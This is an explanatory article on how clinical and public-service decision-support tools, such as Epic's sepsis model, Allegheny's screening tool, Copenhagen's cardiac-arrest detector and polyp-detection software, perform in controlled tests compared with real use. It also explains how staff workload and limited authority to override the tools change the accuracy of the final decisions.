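# Decision-support tools in controlled tests and in real use: how workload and limited authority to override change the results

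## What is a decision-support tool, and what does a test of one measure?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to the person who makes the final decision, such as a nurse, a judge or a benefits officer. Hospitals use these tools to identify patients whose condition is getting worse, courts use them to set conditions for release before trial, and public agencies use them to sort reports and applications. Developers and researchers usually test the tools with attentive users who are free to disagree. In real use, people are often short of time and may face consequences for disagreeing. The same software, with the same error rate, can therefore lead to good decisions in one setting and poor ones in another.

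### Predictions, recommendations and the authority to reject them

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly typical medical tool for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that may clear up by itself or may need an operation. The model estimates the probability that a child will need surgery from ultrasound images of the kidney. This prediction doesn't determine what a doctor should do at 30% or at 60%. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which options to consider.

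American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) make the step from forecast to recommendation explicit. The PSA scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on two scales, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, which is written for officials who adopt the PSA, explains that the scores alone are not recommendations. Local policymakers create a grid that matches each pair of scores to a presumptive level of release, from no added conditions up to close monitoring. A person with no criminal record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, so many jurisdictions add guidance that calls for a higher level in such cases, regardless of the score. A judge who departs from the grid may think the forecast is wrong, or may accept it and disagree with the policy.

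A well-known example in public services is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the child-welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when someone reports suspected maltreatment. It scores the family from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later have to leave home. Staff then decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that the highest-risk referrals default to screen-in, while a score of 12 or less defaults to screen-out if all the children are at least seven years old. Between those groups, staff see a score but no default, so the tool gives only a prediction in some cases and a recommendation in others.

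The line between the two can matter in law. In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the view that software giving a risk score did not qualify for the exemption from medical-device rules that Congress had created for decision support. The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The law firm McDermott's note *FDA loosens the reins* points out that the new version drops the blanket exclusion and includes a risk score among its examples of software against which the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

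An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not the departure is correct. *Formal authority* is what the rules say a member of staff may decide. *Effective authority* is what that person can decide in practice, excluding any decision that would take too long, need permission that is too hard to get, or put their job at too much risk. For example, a benefits officer may be allowed to reject any recommendation, but only with a written justification and a manager's signature. If she has sixty files to clear by the evening, she has formal authority over all sixty but effective authority over perhaps three or four.

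It can be hard to tell from a tool's written rules how much authority staff have to override it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that a flag for automatic screen-in is a default, not a requirement, and reports that staff followed 61% of such flags between December 2016 and November 2018. But Allegheny County's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls the same kind of threshold "mandatory". A newcomer who saw only that word might conclude that staff had no decision to make, though the 61% rate suggests that staff did not read it that way, at least in those years.

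*Automation bias* means following a tool's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). This definition goes back to work by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, use the term more loosely for any tendency to over-rely on automation. *Alert fatigue*, by contrast, is declining attention to alerts after many that were false or useless, and it leads staff to dismiss good advice along with the bad.

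*Verification cost* is the time and effort needed to check a recommendation against the case. Congress had such checking in mind when it wrote the exemption for medical software. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four conditions: the software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns; it must display or analyse medical information; it must give recommendations to health professionals; and it must let them independently review the basis for those recommendations. The kidney model would fail the first condition. The fourth makes review possible but does not ensure that professionals have time to do it.

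### The stages of testing

A *retrospective test* runs a tool on past cases whose outcomes are known, without affecting any decisions. Kwong and colleagues started with a retrospective test, using images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients. They set aside a random fifth for testing and trained the model on the rest. In the test, the model had a sensitivity of 92% (the share of obstructed kidneys that it flagged) and a specificity of 69% (the share of the others that it did not flag). Its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

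The team then ran a *silent trial*, in which a tool runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. From August to December 2020, doctors treated their patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions for 523 kidneys. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model in effect flagged every kidney. The larger cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new set contained PNG files, and once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC recovered to about 0.85. The researchers also suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. After retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

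No retrospective test on the old files would have exposed that fault. Hiding the output also protects the measurement, because the model predicted whether a child would eventually have surgery, and surgeons who saw its predictions might have operated differently. But a silent trial tests only the software. Kwong and colleagues found that the program produced a prediction in under a minute, but that figure doesn't include the time needed to check the prediction.

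The cheapest way to learn what people do with a tool's output is to show it to them in an experiment on prepared cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

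Every reader saw both kinds of suggestion, so the comparison is strong and gives good evidence that wrong advice misleads even experts. But the percentages do not apply to a clinic. The readers believed the suggestions came from a real tool, but there was none, and the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong. The readers also had no patients waiting and no superior who would ask about a disagreement.

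A randomised trial in real use includes those pressures. Researchers randomly assign patients, staff or whole sites to groups with or without the tool, and compare the results. Staff see the output on live cases and are responsible for how they use it. Conditions may still be easier than in later use if the sites volunteered, the staff were recently trained and a study team is there to fix problems.

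After a tool is adopted, monitoring is the only way left to evaluate it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists the data that staff produce when they use a tool: edits, overrides, acceptances, ratings, later actions and indicators of workload. Workload and consequences are fully real only at this stage, but the records can be hard to interpret. If an alert leads a nurse to act and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert with no emergency after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

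| Stage | Do staff see the output? | Do they carry their normal workload? | Do they bear the consequences of disagreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | No | No staff take part | No |
| Experiment on prepared cases | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Silent trial | No | Yes, but the tool plays no part in it | No, they have nothing to disagree with |
| Randomised trial in service | Yes, in the group that has the tool | Mostly, though a trial may bring extra help | Largely, though a trial may soften them |
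| Monitoring after adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool that has passed everything short of a trial in service has therefore had its own accuracy measured under real conditions, but human checking of its output measured only under artificial ones. Many tools have been tested less than this. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at groups that had introduced algorithms to predict deterioration in adult hospital patients. Of these, 71% reported a silent or other prospective evaluation and half ran a small clinical trial. Only two groups reported the algorithm's performance before and after implementation with the same metrics. Every group that reported lower mortality had run a trial. This may be evidence in favour of trials, but a group without one would also have had more trouble detecting a fall in deaths. There is even less evidence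 on the last stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* calls for study protocols that name in advance who may approve, correct or stop an action, and for outcomes that include total workload.

### Why the share of positive cases matters

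Staff who receive an alert want to know how likely it is to be correct. *Positive predictive value* is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is among the cases as well as on the tool:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share positive) ÷ [sensitivity × share positive + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share positive)]

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is tested on 1,000 cases, half of them positive. It flags 450 of the 500 positive cases and 50 of the 500 negative ones, so 90% of its alerts are correct. On a ward where only 2% of cases are positive, the same software would flag 18 of the 20 positive cases in every 1,000 and 98 of the 980 negative ones, so only 18 of its 116 alerts, or about 15.5%, would be correct. Someone who learned during the test to expect nine correct alerts in ten would find that about five in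 six are false on the ward.

In the kidney model's second silent trial, for example, 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed, and the version that used images alone had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. About one in five of its flags was correct. In a set with equal numbers of obstructed and unobstructed kidneys, about two in three would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

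Overall accuracy does not show how the mix of errors changes between testing and service. The tool in the example is right in 900 of 1,000 cases in both settings, but its 100 errors are 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases in the test set, and 98 false alarms and 2 missed cases in service. Staff who are good at spotting false alarms may be poor at noticing cases the tool missed, so a test on a balanced set can give a wrong estimate of how many of the tool's errors they will catch in service.

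### The accuracy of the final decision

For a yes-or-no decision a short formula connects the tool's accuracy with that of the person using it. Suppose the tool is right with probability a, and count silence from an alerting tool as a recommendation to do nothing. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that staff reject. The *wrong-override rate*, w, is the share of its correct recommendations that staff reject. The final decision is right if the tool was right and staff accepted its answer, or if the tool was wrong and they rejected it:

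probability that the final decision is right = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a = 0.9, w = 0.02 and c = 0.6. These values are illustrative and come from no study. In 1,000 cases, the tool is right 900 times, and staff wrongly reject 18 of those recommendations, leaving 882 correct decisions. The tool is wrong 100 times, and staff catch 60 of those errors, which brings the total to 942 correct decisions, or 94.2%. If c falls to 0.1, as it might when nobody has time to check, staff catch only 10 errors and the total falls to 892, or 89.2%.

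Staff who are right 90% of the time unaided would do better with the tool in the first case and worse in the second, though the tool is the same. They would break even if they caught 18% of the tool's errors. Below that rate, the errors they catch don't make up for the correct advice they reject.

The formula also shows why telling staff to be more sceptical is a risky remedy. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so raising w by one percentage point lowers accuracy as much as raising c by nine points increases it. If c stays at 0.6 and w rises from 0.02 to 0.1, accuracy drops to 87%, below the 90% that staff would achieve by always following the tool.

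The model crudely treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors or child-welfare workers would accept. It also assumes a decision with only two possible answers. With more, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong answer. Readers in the mammogram experiment chose among several categories, so the 19.8% is only a lower bound on the catch rate of inexperienced readers. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more broadly to scoring people on whether they accept or reject recommendations. They argue that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and that even a wrong diagnosis may prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. They would keep such measures where they suit the task. That is probably the right way to treat the formula, which fits screening a family in or out much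 better than planning a course of treatment.

An override count alone is not enough to determine how often staff were right to override. In the first example, staff override 60 wrong recommendations and 18 correct ones, or 78 in 1,000. Another team could also override 78 but reject only 10 wrong recommendations and 68 correct ones, and its final accuracy would be 84.2%. Allegheny County's 61% has the same limitation, because it measures only how often staff accepted the default. To learn whether they were right to reject the other 39%, someone would have to establish the correct answer for each family separately.

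## How do tools fare when they move from tests into daily work?

A tool that did well in tests can perform poorly in daily work for several reasons. The data it receives may be worse than the test data or arrive too late. It may be less accurate on the new cases. Staff may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Even a sound decision may have no effect because the patient can't get to the specialist. In the formula for the final decision, poor data and poor accuracy both lower *a*, while the response of staff appears in *c* and *w*. A drop in the model's accuracy is therefore not evidence about how staff respond to it. Many studies reporting that an alert system failed in hospitals compared its scores with diagnoses but did not measure what nurses or doctors did.

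Researchers have studied a few cases closely enough to separate these causes, but the cases are not a random sample. Journals may report failures more often than successes, because a famous product that fails makes a more interesting paper than a modest one that works as expected. In the best-known evaluation of a sepsis alert, the alert performed badly, but Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which such alerts were associated with lower mortality. The cases below illustrate how tools lose performance, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

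### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treated early. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means the model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't about four times in five.

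Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and published a much lower AUROC, 0.63, in 2021. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) includes the result in a review of tools that fell short of expectations, and notes that the model's sensitivity at the alert threshold was only 33%. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations and that the model raised an alert in 18%. So in every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged about 23 of them, along with nearly 160 of the 930 patients without it. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

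In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to a disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He does not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted.

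*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a follow-up study of 77,000 adult patients that measured how much the timing matters. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the model makes its predictions from records that include those orders. The researchers concluded that it was probably picking up the doctors' own suspicions.

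The software and the hospital were the same in all three comparisons, so the loss came from the input data. The most informative data arrived too late for a warning to help. In their critique of how researchers evaluate clinical tools, Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a tool may seem useful in a study but be unnecessary in practice if its output appears after the doctor has entered an order. Much of the Epic model's good score came from such late predictions.

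Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement Jercich quotes, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

A higher threshold could have reduced false alarms, but it could only have lowered the 33% sensitivity. No change of threshold would have altered the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold. The 183 patients are about 7% of those with sepsis in the study. Since the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, staff would have had to examine nearly 40 flagged patients for each one they would otherwise have missed. A hospital might still think that worthwhile for a condition this deadly, if it had the staff.

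Neither Michigan study measured how staff responded to the alerts, so we can't learn from either one whether, for example, a nurse was right to refuse to follow an alert.

### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

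Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four US health systems while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is strong evidence of improvement because both versions scored the same patients and the researchers checked for the fault that had undermined the original.

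Two other evaluations make the picture less clear. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used silent scores from three hospitals near Boston. The table gives the results under each team's version of the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

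| Evaluation | Hospital visits or stays | Did staff see alerts? | AUROC, one score per stay | AUROC, scores judged over time | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | No | 0.89 | 0.84 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 | 62% | 14.5% |

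The two AUROC columns differ because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. To get a single score per stay, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. A doctor on the ward cannot do this because she doesn't know when sepsis will start. When the team instead tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

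They then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one fires, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later, useful alert. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they acknowledge that it cannot make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital that follows this advice should test the model with muting switched on.

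It isn't clear why Tuttle and colleagues found a much lower figure than the other two teams when judging scores over time. They used Epic's general version, while the other hospitals had retrained the model on their own patients. They also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the fact that most sepsis appears early did not raise their figure.

The mix of patients also affects how accurate a tool appears. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, patients went home from the emergency department after 68% of visits, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Much of the higher figure probably reflects the easier task of distinguishing patients well enough to go home from those ill enough to stay.

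Even the choice of definition changes the result. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 under a definition based on the one US regulators use to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under one designed for public-health monitoring. Lobentanzer describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM publicised agreement with a specialist panel as high as 96% in lung cancer. A later Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9% agreement, or 65.8% if it also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration".

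The sepsis AUROC also leaves out patients who got no reliable warning. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis.

The new version ranks patients better than the old one, but about three-quarters or more of the patients it flags do not develop sepsis. The evidence about staff is as limited as before. Staff saw the alerts in Wong and colleagues' study, but the researchers compared scores with diagnoses and did not measure overrides or whether the alerts affected the number of deaths. Their definition of sepsis also requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so alerts that prompted those orders could have made the tool look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that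 any such effect was small.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A model used by Copenhagen's emergency medical service kept its accuracy in live use, but its alerts made little difference to staff. It analysed call audio and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Call-takers who recognise a cardiac arrest quickly can coach the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way. The model's sensitivity was 84.1% on past calls and 85.0% in live use, and its specificity was 97.3% on past calls and 97.4% in live use. Call-takers recognised 77.5% of arrests, with a specificity of 99.6%.

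Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the alerts in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Whenever the model suspected an arrest, a program randomly showed the call-taker an alert or suppressed it. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed an arrest. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15).

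The model added little in the trial, although its sensitivity was 85%, against 77.5% for people. This is partly because only calls the model had flagged could enter the trial, and call-takers without an alert recognised nine in ten of those arrests anyway. If call-takers had acted on every alert, recognition would have risen from 90.5% to 100%. That gain of 9.5 percentage points is still smaller than the 10-point difference Blomberg and colleagues had assumed when they calculated the size of the trial.

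This makes the trial weaker evidence of failure than it first appears. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. If the observed gain of 2.6 points is real, the alerts helped call-takers recognize about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

The timing gives clearer evidence that the alerts had little influence. When alerts were shown, the model flagged the arrest an average of 1.39 minutes into the call, about 20 seconds before the call-taker recognised it. But call-takers took 1.72 minutes to recognise an arrest with alerts and 1.70 minutes without them. They seem to have continued with their own questions until they were satisfied.

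This case also shows that a low override rate can mislead, because staff can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Call-takers failed to recognise only 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw a correct alert, an apparent wrong-override rate of 7%. But they would have reached most of the same decisions without the alerts.

The call-takers had some reason for caution, because only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. Arrests made up fewer than 1% of calls, so even a specificity of 97.4% produced thousands of false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained the call-takers better and that developers should improve the model's specificity. They estimate that call-takers would have recognized 54 more arrests if they had obeyed every alert, but would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. The number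 of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. Many services might accept that trade-off, but a call-taker who has just seen several false alarms in a row cannot easily see it.

In Copenhagen, the tool also lost some performance because the servers were too small, and the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls that came in. The trial included only calls the model had processed, so its results for the alerts don't reflect this loss. A manager assessing the tool's effect on the whole city would have to include the unprocessed calls.

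### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and traditionally send the images to an ophthalmologist. Google developed a deep-learning system to assess the images on the spot.

The system had already done well on images from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) covers 25,326 *gradable* images, meaning ones clear enough to assess. This is a sensible way to compare software with human graders, but a clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs are unclear.

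Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. Some rooms were too bright for good retinal photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as ungradable. Nurses spent time retaking them, and slow internet connections caused further delays. The study's rules required nurses to refer the patient if the system couldn't grade an image, even if the nurse thought she could read it herself. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

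The losses came from the input data and from what happened afterwards. The model may have been just as accurate as before on the images it graded. As an illustration, if it were right about 95% of gradable images and a fifth of images were ungradable, only 76% of all images would get a correct answer on the day. The nurses' judgement could have filled part of that gap, but Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, so letting every nurse overrule the system would also have had risks.

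A larger, later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, describes results for 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, which suggests that the model remained accurate in clinics. Nearly a third of patients (31.5%) were referred because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. Retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure. The accuracy figure is good evidence about the software, but a country with so few specialists could not easily sustain that level of checking in ordinary use.

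### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has had far more randomised trials than the other cases. During the examination, software marks anything on the video that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Researchers usually measure the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous.

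*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found an adenoma in about 45% of examinations with the software and 37% without it. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (Patel and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight non-randomised studies and found rates of 44% with the software and 38% without it, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include no difference.

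That title is stronger than the numbers support. The gain was about eight percentage points in the trials and six in the non-randomised studies, a small drop, and the non-randomised estimate is much less precise. The patients or doctors may also have differed between the periods with and without the software. The better evidence of a shortfall comes from individual centres. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found no improvement at an American centre that simply made the software available to its doctors.

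If the software really does help less in routine use, a likely reason is how staff respond to it. The software can only mark a polyp that the camera has passed over, so the result depends on how slowly and thoroughly the doctor inspects the bowel. Doctors in a trial know that someone is counting what they find. In routine use they may withdraw the camera faster, or stop paying attention to marks that are often false. These explanations are plausible, but comparing detection rates cannot distinguish between them. A higher detection rate also doesn't show whether patients do better afterwards, because many of the extra growths are small and would never have become cancer.

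Using a tool may also make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software. The adenoma detection rate in these was about 28% before the centres introduced the tool and 22% afterwards. If the doctors had come to depend on the software, a trial that compares examinations with and without it could overstate its benefit, because using the tool would have lowered detection in the comparison group. But this was an observational study, and changes in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the decline.

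### Treatment advice for sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends how to treat sepsis rather than predicting it. The model advises how much fluid to give a patient and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. It finds the 100 most similar cases in its records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

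The team started with a retrospective test on 6,928 patients. Since nobody can know how a patient would have fared under a different treatment, they gave more weight to cases in which the doctor happened to do what the model would have advised. They then estimated an overall score for the model's advice and for the doctors' actual decisions, based on deaths and changes in how ill the patients were. The model's advice scored 2.97 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

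This advantage disappeared in complex cases. The model scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors where the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points lower where many of the patient's clinical values were abnormal. Neither deficit was statistically significant by itself, but in both groups the model did significantly worse, relative to the doctors, than it did in other cases. Its relative performance did not drop for patients who were simply very ill. The model's accuracy therefore fell in the cases where doctors would most want help.

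In one study, 228 American critical care physicians each made decisions on four to six complex cases based on real patients. They chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans, which a panel of five sepsis experts had already rated. Without advice, the physicians chose one of the best plans 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.077), so it is unclear whether the advice helped. The rate was 47.9% for physicians who saw a list of options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw a list of options to avoid.

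The physicians did better than if they had always followed the single recommendation, which would have given them a best plan only 31.8% of the time. They tended to choose the recommended plan more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further off. Sivaraman and colleagues think a surprising recommendation made some physicians reconsider the case. The yes-or-no formula can't capture this because it counts an adjusted plan as a rejection.

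Both parts of the study were tests, so they do not show that the tool failed in practice after beating doctors in testing. The two parts used different patients and different standards of success, and the second deliberately selected hard cases. The physicians answered an online survey, took a median of 106 seconds per case and had no responsibility for the patients. The results show that an average over all patients can hide poor advice in difficult cases, but they do not show what effect working an actual intensive care shift would have.

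### The laboratory effect

People may also perform differently in an experiment even when no tool is involved. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms they had personally interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. The researchers then compared each radiologist's decisions in the experiment and in the clinic about which women to call back for further tests.

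On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. The same radiologists read the same images in both settings, so case difficulty and reader skill cannot explain the gap. The laboratory set contained far more cancers than a normal day's screening, which may have changed what the radiologists expected to find. They also knew that no woman's treatment depended on their answers in the laboratory.

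This finding contradicts the common assumption that people work best in a quiet room with a researcher watching. The study was small, predates the current generation of tools, and did not measure how people respond to advice. Still, it gives a reason to suspect that catch rates from experiments on prepared cases may be too low as well as too high. A radiologist with a real patient may check a suggestion more carefully than one in an experiment, if she has time.

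## What does a heavy workload do to the checking of recommendations?

A nurse who has no time to check a recommendation still has to respond to it. She may follow it unchecked, which risks automation bias, or dismiss it unread, as people with alert fatigue do. Both problems can occur on the same busy ward, so a remedy for one, such as telling staff to be more sceptical, can make the other worse.

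### Why staff follow some tools and ignore others

Tired people tend to choose whichever response takes less effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, argues that this often means accepting a tool's output without checking it. It cites a study of heart tracings that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. The diagnosis was already on the page, so accepting it took less effort than reading the tracing to check it.

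A rushed nurse could accept a pre-filled drug dose because accepting it is quicker than checking it. Within the same minute, she could close a deterioration alert because closing it takes a second, while following it may mean walking to the bedside, repeating the observations and phoning a doctor. Whoever designs the screen therefore has a lot of influence over which mistake she makes.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when the tool has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. Staff have a reason other than laziness to check a reliable tool less, since each error takes longer to find. Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches 60% of errors. Staff would spend about 67 minutes on checks for each error they catch if the tool is right 90% of the time,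 and about 11 hours if it is right 99% of the time. The longer it takes to find an error, the easier it is for a manager or a tired nurse to conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Frequent false alarms lead people to stop responding instead. Only about one in eight patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model had sepsis, so if each check took four minutes, a nurse would have spent about half an hour finding one real case. If she closed alerts unread, most would have been false, and ignoring those would have done no harm.

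Staff can learn only from errors they discover. A nurse who responds to a false alarm knows within minutes that she has wasted her time, but if she accepts a wrong "all clear", the patient may get worse days later under another team, or years later in the case of a missed cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. We would expect this if people learn from feedback, because an "all clear" ends the search that might have exposed the mistake. Fear of punishment for overriding a recommendation also affects whether staff accept it, and can outweigh the effect of feedback.

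### How much checking fits into an hour

A few extra patients can leave a nurse without enough time to check every alert. Suppose she gets 1.2 alerts per patient per hour, each alert takes 4 minutes to check, and her other duties leave 25 minutes an hour free. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. With five patients, she gets six alerts an hour and can check them all in 24 minutes. With eight patients, she gets 9.6 alerts an hour, which would take 38.4 minutes to check, so she has time for only about 65% of them.

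We can apply the accuracy formula by treating each alert as a yes-or-no recommendation and using the earlier values. The tool is right 90% of the time, and when the nurse checks, the catch rate is 0.6 and the wrong-override rate is 0.02. If she follows every alert she can't check, both rates fall in proportion to the share she does check, to 0.39 and 0.013. The final decision is then right 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% when she checks every alert.

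If she dismisses the alerts she can't check, the result is far worse. She then rejects about 36% of the tool's correct recommendations, and only 64.8% of final decisions are right.

| Patients | Minutes of checking needed per hour | Share of alerts checked | Decisions right if she follows the rest | Decisions right if she dismisses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 100% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
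| 6 | 28.8 | 87% | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| 8 | 38.4 | 65% | 92.7% | 64.8% |
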